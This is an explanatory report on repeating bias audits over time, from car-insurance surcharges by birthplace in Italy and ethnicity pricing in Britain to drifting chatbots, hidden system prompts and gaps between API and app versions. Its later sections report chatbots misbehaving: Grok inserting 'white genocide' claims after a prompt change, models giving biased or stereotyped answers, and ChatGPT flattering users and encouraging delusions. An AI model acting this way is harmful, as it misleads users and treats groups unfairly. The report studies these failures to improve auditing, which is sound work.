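The new profiles varied ten details instead of seven. Rondina and colleagues added marital status (married, single or widowed), education (a master's degree or no qualification) and employment (employed or looking for a job). Adding these to the old design would have multiplied its 2,160 profiles by twelve. The website also blocked automated queries, even when the researchers sent them from changing internet addresses, so they had to enter some profiles by hand. To keep the work manageable, they cut the values they considered least relevant.

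The researchers dropped Rome as a place of residence but kept it as a birthplace. They removed 18-year-olds because Italian law restricts them to low-powered cars, and claims class 14, where new drivers start, because its prices in 2020 had fallen between those of classes 9 and 18. They also dropped Romania because it belongs to the European Union, and replaced Ghana and Laos with Morocco and China, whose citizens form the largest African and Asian communities in Italy.

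Replacing the countries made the results relevant to far more people but harder to interpret, because a surcharge for Moroccans, unlike one for Laotians, could have come from accident data.

### Morocco, China and the added details

Drivers born in Morocco and China paid much more than matching drivers born in Milan. The table gives the paired differences that only the 2024 audit reported. As before, a positive figure means the first driver in the pair paid more.

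| Pair | Median, cheapest quote | Median, five cheapest | Mean, five cheapest | Ties, five cheapest | 5th to 95th percentile, five cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Morocco vs Milan | €125 | €252 | €371 | 0% | −€178 to €1,187 |
| Born in China vs Milan | €103 | €128 | €200 | 4% | −€75 to €712 |
| Living in Naples vs Milan | €147 | €278 | €657 | 23% | −€346 to €1,954 |
| Aged 25 vs 32 | €64 | €211 | €285 | 1% | €0 to €877 |
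| No qualification vs master's degree | €0 | €99 | €236 | 29% | −€7 to €896 |
| Looking for a job vs employed | €0 | €22 | €135 | 24% | −€188 to €769 |
| Widowed vs married | €0 | €35 | €110 | 25% | −€56 to €515 |
| Single vs married | €0 | €10 | €42 | 26% | −€116 to €238 |

Two averages in the paper's text do not match its tables. Rondina and colleagues write that Moroccan-born drivers paid €200 more on average, and that residents of Milan paid €128 less than residents of Naples. Their table for the five cheapest quotes instead gives differences of €371 and €657. The €200 and €128 are in the rows for Chinese and Naples birthplaces, so someone probably copied from the wrong rows.

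Hardly any Moroccan-born driver saw the same price as the matching driver from Milan. One in twenty faced a surcharge of at least €1,187 on the five cheapest quotes. On the cheapest quote, however, one Moroccan-born driver in twenty saw a price at least €255 lower than the matching driver's. Either an insurer's formula gave those drivers a lower price, or the company with the best offer was missing from the Milan-born driver's page. Missing quotes could also disadvantage Moroccan-born drivers, because one of the six companies quoted for them less often than for other drivers.

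According to Rondina and colleagues, a 2021 European directive bars surcharges based on nationality. The website asks for birthplace rather than nationality, so someone who was born in Morocco, left as a child and later became an Italian citizen would still have to enter Morocco.

The education result is new and surprisingly large. Drivers with no qualification paid a median of €99 more on the five cheapest quotes than drivers with a master's degree. Rondina and colleagues suggest that education, marital status and employment may stand in for age. That seems unlikely here, because both drivers in a pair state the same age, so the insurer already knows it. On the cheapest quote, the median difference was zero for all three details, so drivers who took that quote usually paid little or nothing extra for having no qualification.

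### Naples, Rome and gender in both waves

A foreign birthplace still raised the price in 2024, but the two audits tested no foreign birth country in common, so they can't show whether the surcharge grew. Only three comparisons appear in both audits: Naples with Milan, Rome with Milan, and women with men.

| Pair | Quote | Median, 2020 | Median, 2024 | Ties, 2020 | Ties, 2024 | 5th to 95th percentile, 2020 | 5th to 95th percentile, 2024 |
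|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Naples vs Milan | Cheapest | €27 | €29 | 27% | 10% | −€60 to €274 | −€8 to €538 |
| Born in Naples vs Milan | Five cheapest | €53 | €113 | 6% | 4% | −€50 to €331 | −€199 to €382 |
| Born in Rome vs Milan | Cheapest | €10 | €8 | 23% | 25% | −€238 to €207 | €0 to €10 |
| Born in Rome vs Milan | Five cheapest | €7 | €2 | 5% | 71% | −€202 to €240 | €0 to €9 |
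| Woman vs man | Cheapest | €0 | €0 | 78% | 89% | −€48 to €127 | −€14 to €6 |
| Woman vs man | Five cheapest | €0 | €0 | 39% | 78% | −€173 to €187 | −€61 to €128 |
| Control pairs | Cheapest | €0 | €0 | 93% | 98% | −€33 to €0 | €0 to €0 |
| Control pairs | Five cheapest | €0 | €0 | 89% | 98% | −€6 to €11 | €0 to €0 |

The Naples surcharge remained in 2024, and its median on the five cheapest quotes more than doubled. The effect of a Rome birthplace shrank to a few euros. Gender still changed some prices, but far fewer than in the original audit.

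For Rome, the spread of the price differences is more informative than the share of ties. In 2020, a Rome birthplace could move the average of the five cheapest quotes by more than €200 in either direction. In 2024, the difference was between €0 and €9 for nine pairs in ten. The share of ties rose to 71% on the five cheapest quotes but stayed at about a quarter on the cheapest one. This gap is mainly due to the €5 threshold for ties. A typical difference of €8 on a single quote is above the threshold, but if only one or two of the five quotes differ by that much, the average moves by €2 or €3 and the pair counts as a tie.

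Part of the rise in gender ties could come from less random variation in the website's quotes, since the control pairs also agreed more often. But this noise alone can't explain how much the gap between gender pairs and control pairs shrank. On the five cheapest quotes, the share of gender pairs that differed by more than €5 was 50 percentage points above the control pairs' share in 2020 and 20 points above it in 2024.

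The sign test for gender on the five cheapest quotes was significant in 2024 (p < 0.05) but not in 2020. Rondina and colleagues still reasonably conclude that neither gender was at a systematic disadvantage. They had 3,840 gender pairs, against 1,080 in the first wave, and a larger sample can reveal a much smaller imbalance. The mean difference between women and men was only €4, compared with €10 between identical queries. Since 98% of these control pairs agreed to within €5, a few must have differed by hundreds of euros to raise the mean to €10.

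Two analyses of the same 7,680 queries disagree on how often quotes tied. Regragui analysed the queries a year before the later paper and found similar medians for the cheapest quote, such as €28 for Naples and €8 for Rome. But the thesis reports ties for only 24% of gender pairs and 1% of Rome pairs, while the later paper reports 89% and 25%. If the thesis is right, ties for gender and Rome became rarer after 2020.

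The later paper is probably more reliable than the thesis. In the thesis, the comparisons for gender, employment, education and marital status all have 23% or 24% ties and a similar spread in both directions. Pairs that accidentally differed in a second detail would produce this pattern, because the extra differences would widen the spread but leave the median roughly unchanged. Neither work explains the discrepancy, but both find the Naples surcharge, so its survival is more certain than the fading of the Rome and gender effects.

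### Did the Naples surcharge really double?

Inflation probably does not explain the doubled surcharge. Both audits report prices in euros of the day, but the average price of compulsory car insurance was almost the same in both periods. It was €389 in the third quarter of 2020, according to L'Espresso's *Rc Auto, così le assicurazioni guadagnano grazie alla pandemia* (2021), and €391 in November 2023, according to IVASS's *IPER* (2024). These averages cover all Italian drivers, while the audits tested young drivers, half of whom lived in an expensive city in the 2024 audit. Their prices may have changed differently, though probably not by enough to double a surcharge.

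The length of the results page is a more plausible explanation. Based on the number of quotes each paper lists per product, the 2020 audit collected about nine quotes per driver and the 2024 audit between five and six. The five cheapest quotes therefore made up roughly the cheaper half of the page in 2020 but nearly the whole page in 2024. Because the 2024 average took in the most expensive offers, it would include surcharges that the 2020 average left out.

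The thesis offers some support for this. Regragui averaged the three cheapest quotes instead of five and found a median Naples surcharge of €29, the same as Rondina and colleagues found using only the cheapest quote. For Morocco, the median surcharge was €102 on three quotes, against €252 on five in the later paper. Most of the increase apparently comes from the fourth and fifth quotes. In 2020 the results page listed well over five quotes, whereas in 2024 the fifth was often the last.

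The mix of drivers changed too. Half of the 2024 profiles were of drivers in Naples, up from a third, and a quarter were of drivers in the worst claims class, up from a sixth. Both groups pay more, so an insurer that adds a fixed percentage for birthplace would add more euros for them. Removing the 18-year-olds, who also pay more, would have lowered the surcharge in euros. The published medians don't show which effect was larger.

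A stricter comparison would use only the drivers that both audits tested. Limiting the data to employed, single drivers with the birthplaces, ages, cities and claims classes common to both audits leaves 384 profiles in 2020 and 384 in 2024 at each level of education. That would give 128 pairs for Naples against Milan in the first wave, enough to see whether a median had doubled. The match would still be imperfect, because the best-rated drivers in 2020 had held their claims class for a year or more, and the 2024 profiles do not specify this. Dividing each surcharge by the Milan-born driver's price would also adjust for general price changes.

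Until someone does this, the cheapest quote is the safer basis for a comparison because it depends less on the length of the page. The median Naples surcharge on the cheapest quote barely changed, from €27 to €29, but one Naples-born driver in twenty faced a surcharge of at least €538 in 2024, up from €274. However, a few more high-risk profiles would affect this upper end the most.

### One market and several insurers

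Suppose five insurers quote for a driver born in Naples, and two add €100 because of the birthplace. The average surcharge is €40. Then an insurer that ignores birthplace leaves the website, and one that adds €100 joins. The average rises to €60, although no insurer has changed its formula.

The same arithmetic could make discrimination seem to fade. If a company that priced by gender stopped selling through the website between 2020 and 2024, gender ties would rise even if the company kept pricing by gender elsewhere. The first wave had nine companies and the second had six, so at least three left the results. The two audits show what a driver could find on one website at two dates, which is what matters to someone buying a policy there, but they don't show whether any one insurer kept or dropped a factor.

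Readers would need a key to the company codes to track an insurer from one audit to the next. Fabris and colleagues numbered the companies arbitrarily, so C1 in the second audit may not be c1 in the first. The codes also differ between the two accounts of the 2024 audit. The product that appeared for every driver is C9 in the thesis and C1/a in the later paper. Four of the nine insurers seemed to ignore birthplace in 2020, but nobody outside the research team can check whether they were still on the website in 2024 or whether they still ignored birthplace.

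Quixa and Admiral, two of the companies that Regragui names, gave up pricing by citizenship in 2012. Both appeared in the 2024 results, but neither the thesis nor the paper breaks the birthplace surcharge down by company, so their contribution to it is unknown. Rondina and colleagues released their data and code, which should let someone calculate the surcharge for each product in 2024. A comparison with 2020 would still need the older key.

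Insurers also change their prices by different amounts. In the year to the third quarter of 2021, the average premium fell by 5.6%, but the change at individual companies ranged from a fall of 10.6% to a rise of 1.1%, according to IVASS's *Bollettino statistico IPER terzo trimestre 2021* (2021). When one insurer cuts its prices and a rival does not, the five cheapest companies change, and so does the surcharge that drivers see.

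According to the 2024 paper, one company's products supplied nearly half of all the quotes. At least two of its products appeared on almost every page, so its formula heavily affects any average of five quotes. A single decision by that company could have produced much of the change between the waves.

### Three waves in Britain

Insurers in the UK do not ask for a customer's ethnicity, so an auditor cannot run a paired test by changing that answer on the form. Citizens Advice, a charity that helps people with debt and consumer problems, instead compared what its clients paid. The first wave used the budgets of 18,000 people who had come for help with debt in 2021. People of colour spent £250 a year more on car insurance than white people. The gap, which the charity called an "ethnicity penalty", remained after adjusting for gender, age and income.

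The charity also commissioned 649 test quotes for six invented customers in eight postcodes, keeping most other details the same. Quotes were at least £280 a year higher in postcodes where more than half of residents came from ethnic minorities, according to The Independent's *Motorists paying ‘ethnicity penalty’ for car insurance, says Citizens Advice*. The closest British counterpart to the Italian birthplace test was changing the customer's name. Insurance Business' *Ethnicity penalty in the insurance market* reported that this made no significant difference, so there was no sign that insurers were treating two people at the same address differently.

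BBC Verify, the broadcaster's fact-checking team, later ran a similar test on a larger scale, requesting quotes for identical drivers at 6,000 English addresses. Prices were a third higher in some of the areas with the largest minority populations, according to Insurance Post's *Exploring the ethnicity penalty in insurance*. Unlike the Italian surcharges, this large effect of address could reflect local traffic or theft, so BBC Verify took crime and accident levels into account.

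The Association of British Insurers replied to the first report that insurers never use ethnicity to set prices, according to The National's *Ethnic minority drivers in UK pay more for car insurance* (2022). The association accepted that the findings raised an important public policy question.

A year later, Hann, Lynn and colleagues repeated the budget analysis in *Discriminatory Pricing* (2023) for more than 15,000 people who had sought help in 2022. After adjusting for age, gender and income, they estimated that people of colour paid £864 a year and white people £616, a gap of £249. The gap was £297 for Black clients and £215 for Asian clients. Their model explained only about 20% of the variation in what people paid.

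The two gaps are so similar that the first is unlikely to have come from an unusual group of clients. But neither analysis accounted for the client's car, claims record or address, and repeating a comparison does not remove an error that both waves share. If clients of colour more often live in cities, where insurers expect more claims, the gap will appear every year even if insurers treat similar customers alike. The Italian researchers have less of this problem because they chose every detail of both drivers themselves.

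The charity published its third and latest wave in 2024, based on 20,495 people. The gap was £307, 23% more than in the second wave. Average car insurance prices rose by 25% in 2023, according to Citizens Advice's *Popping the Bonnet*, so the penalty may have grown only because everyone's premium did. The charity also adjusted for disability in this wave, which makes the figures slightly less comparable with earlier ones.

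### The regulator's claims data

Citizens Advice had asked the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British insurers, to investigate. The FCA published its findings in December 2025 (Croucher, 2025, *FCA Links Car Insurance 'Ethnicity Penalty' To Claims Rates*). The regulator could obtain insurers' own figures for expected and actual claims, which neither the charity nor the Italian researchers had. In *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales*, Barakov, Barrett and colleagues analysed 6.1 million policies that provided cover between 2019 and early 2024. The policies did not record ethnicity, so the team used census figures for the policyholder's neighbourhood, an area of 1,000 to 3,000 residents.

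In simplified form, their model was

log(premium) = *a* + *b* × log(expected claims) + *c* × (minority share of the area) + other factors + area effect + error.

The other factors include the customer's age group, whether the area is urban or rural, the insurer and the type of policy. The coefficient *c* measures how premiums vary with the minority share among policies that match on every other factor in the model. If insurers charged more in diverse areas only because they expected more claims there, *c* would be about zero.

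The unexplained difference was small but above zero. In Luton, where 43% of residents are from minority ethnic backgrounds, the average premium was £627. The unadjusted difference was almost £300, of which the model left £28 unexplained. In Ipswich, where the share is 6%, the unexplained part was £4 of £356. In *Motor insurance pricing and local area ethnicity*, Reynolds writes for the FCA that the regulator doesn't know why the remainder exists and "probably can't". Possible reasons include motoring convictions, overheads and less certain risk estimates.

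The weak point is the expected claims figure, which comes from the insurers' own models. If an insurer overestimated claims in Luton, the regression would treat the overestimate as risk and miss an unfair surcharge. Barakov and colleagues checked for this by comparing expected with actual claims. The difference was roughly constant across areas, except in the most diverse tenth, where expected claims exceeded actual ones by slightly more, mostly because of outliers. When they removed policies with zero claims, actual claims rose faster than expected ones as the minority share increased, which would count in the insurers' favour.

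This is somewhat reassuring, but the data on actual claims were poor. The claims figure was missing or zero for 53% of policies, and the researchers could not always tell whether a policy had no claims or a missing record. They therefore couldn't run the main regression on actual claims.

The FCA and Citizens Advice also measured different things. Citizens Advice compared people but lacked claims data, while the FCA compared neighbourhoods without knowing who the customers were. The FCA's £28 is therefore not an estimate of how much more a person of colour pays than a white neighbour with the same car and record. Citizens Advice's small test of names is still the best evidence for that comparison.

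A price gap can raise a legal question even when risk fully explains it. Under the Equality Act, a rule that applies to everyone but leaves a protected group worse off is indirect discrimination unless it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Hann and colleagues argued that insurers should have to prove that their pricing meets this test. Insurers had told the FCA what steps they take to avoid unlawful discrimination, and the regulator saw no indication of illegal pricing in their answers.

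By July 2026 Citizens Advice had largely accepted the FCA's explanation, agreeing in a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee that the differences were "largely explained by pricing of risk" (Beyond the Vote, *Correspondence from Citizens Advice on consumer finance follow-up, dated 6 July 2026*, 2026). The charity was disappointed that nobody had gone on to explore ways to help people who pay more. It had proposed vouchers for low-income drivers, but neither of the two policy groups it approached took up the idea.

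## 2023 to 2026: chatbots that change under one name, and hidden system prompts

A driver can see that a premium has gone up, but a chatbot user may get no sign that the developer has changed the model or its instructions, because the name on the screen can stay the same. In 2023, three researchers measured how much a chatbot can change in three months.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March and June 2023

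Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, put the same questions to the March and June snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI's API still offered both snapshots of each model. The researchers used the default system prompt and set the temperature to 0.1 to keep randomness low. The table gives their results in percent.

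| Task | Measure | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling prime numbers from others | Correct | 84.0 | 51.1 | 49.6 | 76.2 |
| Counting "happy" numbers, an arithmetic puzzle | Correct | 83.6 | 35.2 | 30.6 | 48.2 |
| Sensitive questions | Answered directly | 21.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| Opinion survey | Answered | 97.6 | 22.1 | 94.3 | 96.7 |
| Questions that need several facts | Exact match | 1.2 | 37.8 | 22.8 | 14.0 |
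| Writing code | Runs as delivered | 52.0 | 10.0 | 22.0 | 2.0 |
| US medical licensing exam | Correct | 86.6 | 82.1 | 54.3 | 54.7 |
| Visual puzzles | Exact match | 24.6 | 27.2 | 10.9 | 14.3 |

The two models often moved in opposite directions. On both number tasks, GPT-4 got much worse and GPT-3.5 got better. Random variation between runs explains little of the drift, at least on the opinion survey, where the researchers ran each version of GPT-3.5 twice. The two runs of the March version disagreed on 2.8% of the questions and the two runs of the June version on 7.0%, but 27% of the answers changed between March and June.

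Some tendencies were more stable. Facchini cites a different Chen and colleagues (2025), who tested GPT-3.5 for 18 biases in managerial decisions and found its answers largely consistent between an early and a late version.

### A test with only prime numbers

The prime-number result attracted the most attention, but the drop first reported was larger than the one in the table. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4's score on 500 numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported. It looked as if GPT-4 could no longer identify prime numbers.

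But all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100% and one that always answered "no" would have scored zero. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, therefore tested the models on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. They found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite", while GPT-3.5 had switched the other way. Most of the time, neither model checked for divisors. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the models' behaviour had changed but that there was no evidence of a loss of ability.

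Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers in a revised version of the paper, which gave the 84.0% and 51.1% in the table. The breakdown supports much of the criticism. In June, GPT-4 classified 98.7% of all the numbers as composite (the paper misprints this sum as 99.7%), and a model that classifies nearly every number as composite will score about 50% whenever half of them are. In March, it had correctly classified 98% of the primes and 70% of the composites.

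That 70% is better than Narayanan and Kapoor's result, probably because they left out every composite with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues sampled from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about two-thirds of which end in an even digit or a 5. The March version may have recognised few composites beyond these easy ones.

GPT-4 had also stopped following the prompt's instruction to think step by step, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. Without that instruction, the March version scored only 59.6%, so most of its lead over the June version came from writing out the steps.

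A fairness audit can have the same flaw as the first prime-number test. Suppose a model scores job applicants out of 100 and takes off five points for a foreign-sounding name. The auditor's test applicants would all score 72 without the deduction. In the first wave, the model accepts anyone who scores at least 60, so applicants with 72 and 67 all pass and the auditor finds no disparity. By the second wave, the model requires 70, so it rejects every applicant with a foreign-sounding name and accepts the rest.

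The new disparity does affect the people who are turned away, but the penalty was five points both times, and only the threshold changed. To tell a changed penalty from a changed threshold, the auditor needs test applicants of every quality, from very weak to excellent, just as the prime-number test needed composite numbers.

Refusals can mislead in a similar way. GPT-4 answered 98% of the opinion survey questions in March and 22% in June, so an auditor who compared only the answers would have lost most of the sample. If a model refuses more often for one group, that difference is itself a disparity, like the missing insurance quotes.

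The coding result shows how automatic scoring can mislead. GPT-4's June version put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running. Once Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, 70% of the programs were correct, up from 52% for the earlier version. A script that looks for "yes" or "no" in a model's answers could misread a new version in the same way, so auditors should keep the full answers.

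### How a system prompt changes an answer

Chen and colleagues compared different versions of each model, but a developer can also alter a chatbot's behaviour without changing the model. Before a chatbot answers, its model receives one long text containing the developer's system prompt, then any instructions from the business that built the product, and then the conversation. Special markers separate the parts, and developers train models to give the system prompt priority when instructions conflict.

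The model uses this whole text to calculate the probability of each possible next piece of its answer. Changing a sentence in the system prompt changes those probabilities and sometimes the answer. The weights stay the same, so the developer doesn't need to rename the model.

In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) point out that each party sees only the instructions it wrote. If a recruitment company finds that its chatbot treats women worse, it cannot tell whether the cause is its own prompt, the model developer's prompt or a combination of the two.

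### Experiments on prompts and bias

Neumann and colleagues tested what happens when a system prompt mentions a characteristic of the user, such as religion or sexual orientation. They used one large and one small model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each model wrote 200-word descriptions of 50 demographic groups, and repeated this for readers from each of those groups. The reader's identity appeared either in the system prompt ("You are talking to...") or in the user's message ("I am...").

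A separate program scored how negative each description was. If *s*ᵢⱼ is the score for group *j* when the reader belongs to group *i*, the bias in describing group *j* is the range across readers:

*B*ⱼ = maxᵢ *s*ᵢⱼ − minᵢ *s*ᵢⱼ.

The researchers averaged this over all the groups and subtracted the result for user messages from the result for system prompts. On a scale from 0 to 1, the difference was 0.335 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.197 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.127 for GPT-4o. Among the smaller models, it was 0.227 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 0.062 for Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B and −0.003 for GPT-4o mini. The paper says system prompts produced more bias in every model, but GPT-4o mini is an exception.

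When the system prompt identified the reader as a socialist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that centrists help maintain economic inequality and the exploitation of workers. When that identification appeared in the user's message instead, the model described centrists as people who value pragmatism.

The two conditions also differed in wording. The system prompt told the model to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity", and the user's message did not. This instruction may well explain much of the effect, so the experiment doesn't show that position alone matters. The distinction is less important for an auditor, because in either case two sentences that a user would never see changed how the same model described people.

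In a second experiment, the models ranked four cases by priority in each of 40 scenarios. One scenario involved patients waiting for an organ transplant. When the system prompt identified the user as Black, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the patients A, C, B, D and answered in an imitation of Black American speech. When the same information was in the user's message instead, it ranked them A, B, C, D and wrote in its usual style.

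Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree. Without ties, it is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Here five of the six pairs agree, so τ = (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. In five of the six models (all but Claude 3.5 Haiku), an explicit identity in the system prompt moved the rankings further from those the model gave with no identity. Some of the smaller shifts may be noise, even though the researchers set the temperature to zero.

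*Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) takes a more direct approach by removing the default system prompt from image generators that use a language model to interpret the user's request. Without it, the model's internal representation of neutral requests had weaker associations with gender, and demographic terms appeared much less often when the researchers turned the representation back into text. The representation still matched the original request about as closely as before. The default prompt had apparently been adding stereotypes that the user hadn't asked for.

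A business's system prompt may also determine how the model judges people, such as whether it scores applicants one at a time or ranks them against each other. An earlier benchmark on charitable aid reported that the same models favoured minority applicants when scoring but penalised some of them when ranking. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, changing only the applicant's name.

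The scoring advantage reappeared at about half its published size. The researchers could rule out a ranking penalty as large as the published one in hiring, but not in lending or triage. Being listed first helped a candidate as much as any demographic difference they measured. A company that rewrites its prompt to ask for a ranking instead of scores could therefore change the result of an audit, even if the model's underlying bias stays the same.

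Measured bias also depends on the language of the prompt. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) reports that, in a test of eleven models, gender bias was much stronger in Mandarin and racial bias was stronger in English. In *RupeeBias* (2026), which tests economic guidance for people in India, switching to Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, changed both the size of the gaps and which groups fared better. An auditor who translates a test between waves could mistake the effect of the language for a change in the model.

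### Changes to Grok's prompt

One well-documented prompt change in a live product involved Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. On May 14, 2025, Grok began bringing up alleged violence against white people in South Africa when users of the social network X asked about other things. Users noticed the problem, which lasted a few hours, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*. In a statement quoted in Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*, xAI said someone had made an unauthorized change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time.

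An auditor who tested Grok that day would have measured the effect of this instruction, but one who tested it a week before and a week after would probably have missed it.

This was the second time that year that xAI had blamed an unauthorized change, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The first was in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources. The company already had a review process for prompt changes, but whoever made the change in May got around it. xAI promised stricter reviews and round-the-clock monitoring, and began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code.

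The published prompts did not let outsiders check xAI's explanation. heise online found no sign of the manipulation in them, and xAI did not say how an unauthorized person had gained access. Grok's own account of its instructions was not reliable evidence either, since language models can make up such accounts. Grok had also questioned the historical consensus on how many people died in the Holocaust, and The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had not said whether the same prompt change was the cause. xAI later reversed other changes to the prompt after Grok gave racist responses.

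The cases from 2026, such as the line Anthropic added to Claude Code's system prompt in April, provide less evidence about discrimination. In August, Grok users received nonsensical answers, which The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026) attributes to a technical glitch. Without information from the company, an auditor could easily mistake such a glitch for a new prompt or model.

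A product's name may not even show which company made the model. In October 2026 Musk said Grok Bot would use Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (Constantin, 2026, *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*). An auditor who tests Grok Bot before and after such a switch could be comparing models from two different developers.

### Which companies publish their prompts

Anthropic was publishing system prompts for its Claude apps before xAI released its own, though Neowin called xAI's release the first by a frontier AI company. The earliest of Anthropic's published prompts is dated July 2024. In May 2025, the two were among the few major AI companies publishing their system prompts, according to Techyes' *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*.

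Anthropic was still publishing its system prompts in 2026. In *Configuration, Not Conscience*, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) merged four public collections of system prompts in June and July. The merged set had 407 prompts from 62 companies. They classed only 31 as official, all of them Anthropic's, and the latest was from May 28, 2026. The rest were leaks or reconstructions. The collections don't fully cover what companies publish, since xAI had put its prompts on GitHub the year before.

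Researchers in 2026 were relying on unofficial copies of the system prompts for ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, used publicly circulating copies and warned that these might be incomplete or out of date. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, found that the settings of consumer chatbots were not public in enough detail for independent evaluation.

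Even Anthropic's official prompts appear to be only part of what the model receives. Patsakis and colleagues compared the official and leaked prompts for five Claude models. The official ones averaged 3,080 words and the leaked ones 20,215. By a rough automatic classification, 57% of the leaked text described tools and how to use them, compared with 17% of the official text. Safety rules made up 9% of the leaked text and 34% of the official text.

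The researchers also broke each official prompt into sequences of five words and looked for them in the leaked copy. For four of the models, they found between 76% and 94% of the sequences, which suggests the leaks are largely genuine. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 they found only 38%, possibly because that leak is from a different date or because someone reconstructed it badly.

Outsiders cannot verify either kind of prompt, because only the company can see what it sends to the model. A published prompt is still useful to an auditor. If its wording changes between two waves, the auditor can run the test with both wordings and see whether the change affects the result. But the company may have changed the unpublished part even if the published prompt stays the same.

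### The API and the app

An auditor who uses the API chooses the system prompt or leaves it empty, which makes the test easier to repeat. But most people use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini through an app, where the company adds its own instructions and filters. The access route matters more for chatbots than it did for the one Italian insurer that Fabris and colleagues followed, whose surcharges were similar on the comparison website and the company's own site.

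Between March and May 2026, Wang and colleagues sent the same questions to seven chatbot apps and to the closest matching API models. They used a new browser session for each run, switched off personalisation, and submitted each question to the app and the API within seconds of each other. Across nine tests, the API models were 3.4 percentage points more accurate on average. They were also more consistent: two runs of the same question were both right or both wrong 96.9% of the time, compared with 94.8% for the apps.

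One of the nine tests, BBQ, measures social bias with questions designed to elicit stereotyped answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on a sample of 200 questions, averaged over five runs.

| Model | API | App | App minus API |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Instant | 91.5 | 93.9 | +2.4 |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 92.8 | 90.8 | −2.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 84.0 | −4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.6 | 93.1 | −1.5 |
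| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.1 | 93.7 | −3.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 94.0 | 91.0 | −3.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Thinking | 94.2 | 91.3 | −2.9 |

The two GPT models show why this matters for a repeated audit. Through the API, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 1.3 points higher than GPT 5.3 Instant. In the app, it scored 3.1 points lower. The change in the app equals the change in the API plus the change in the gap between them:

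−3.1 = 1.3 + (−2.0 − 2.4).

An auditor using the API would have reported a slight improvement, while people using the app got a model that did worse on the test. The two gaps differ by about 4.5 points before rounding, with a standard error of roughly 1.2 if their errors are independent, so the difference is probably not due to chance. But a lower BBQ score does not necessarily mean more prejudice, because a wrong answer can also go against the stereotype.

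Hidden system prompts are an obvious possible explanation, so Wang and colleagues added the circulating copies to their API requests for five of the models. Consistency fell to about the level of the apps, but the average size of the accuracy gap, ignoring its direction, fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Changing the temperature and related settings had no significant effect on accuracy. Either the copies were wrong in some important way or most of the gap comes from something else. The researchers could not rule out that the companies run different versions of the model in the app and the API.

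Other comparisons also found gaps that reversed from one model to the next. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), an AI model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial beliefs in 56 long conversations with ChatGPT. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and encouragement of delusions, through the API as in the app, while ChatGPT-5 behaved somewhat worse in the app. OpenAI offered both API models specifically so that people could evaluate ChatGPT's behaviour. The exact sizes of these gaps are uncertain because there were only 14 conversations for each combination of model and access route.

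Kirgis and colleagues also tested the same API name again two months later and found that its behaviour had completely reversed.

Pu and colleagues asked the ChatGPT app and the API 50 health questions, three times each. With GPT-5.3, 98% of the app's answers invited the user to continue the conversation, compared with 71% of the API's. With GPT-5.4, the figures were 67% for the app and 99% for the API. The medical content differed much less. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap in medical concepts between two GPT-5.3 answers was 0.65 when both came from the app or both from the API, and 0.62 when one came from each.

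This is mildly encouraging for audits of decisions rather than tone. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) is much less reassuring. It gave personality questionnaires to seven models and found lower hostility scores through the API than in the apps. An audit of how politely a chatbot treats different groups could be especially misleading if it uses only the API.

None of these comparisons sent matched pairs, such as two applicants who differ only in their names, through both the app and the API, though BBQ comes closest. It is therefore unknown how much a disparity in hiring or lending decisions differs between the two. An auditor also can't measure the gap between app and API once and use it to correct later API results, because the gap can reverse when a new model arrives.

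Testing the apps directly is slow. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 questions every three hours to avoid overloading the services, and at that rate 10,000 questions would take more than eight days. The apps' terms of service may also restrict automated use. For a bank or recruiter that builds its own software on a model, the API is the right place to test, as long as the auditor uses the same system prompt as the company.

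## 2025 to 2026: one bias test run three times on five providers' models

An auditor who works through the API can send exactly the same request a year later if the company still serves the model. Facchini gave language models from several companies the same investment decision in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026. By September 2026, three of the four original models were no longer available on the services Facchini had used, and the fourth gave a different pattern of answers.

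### The investment test

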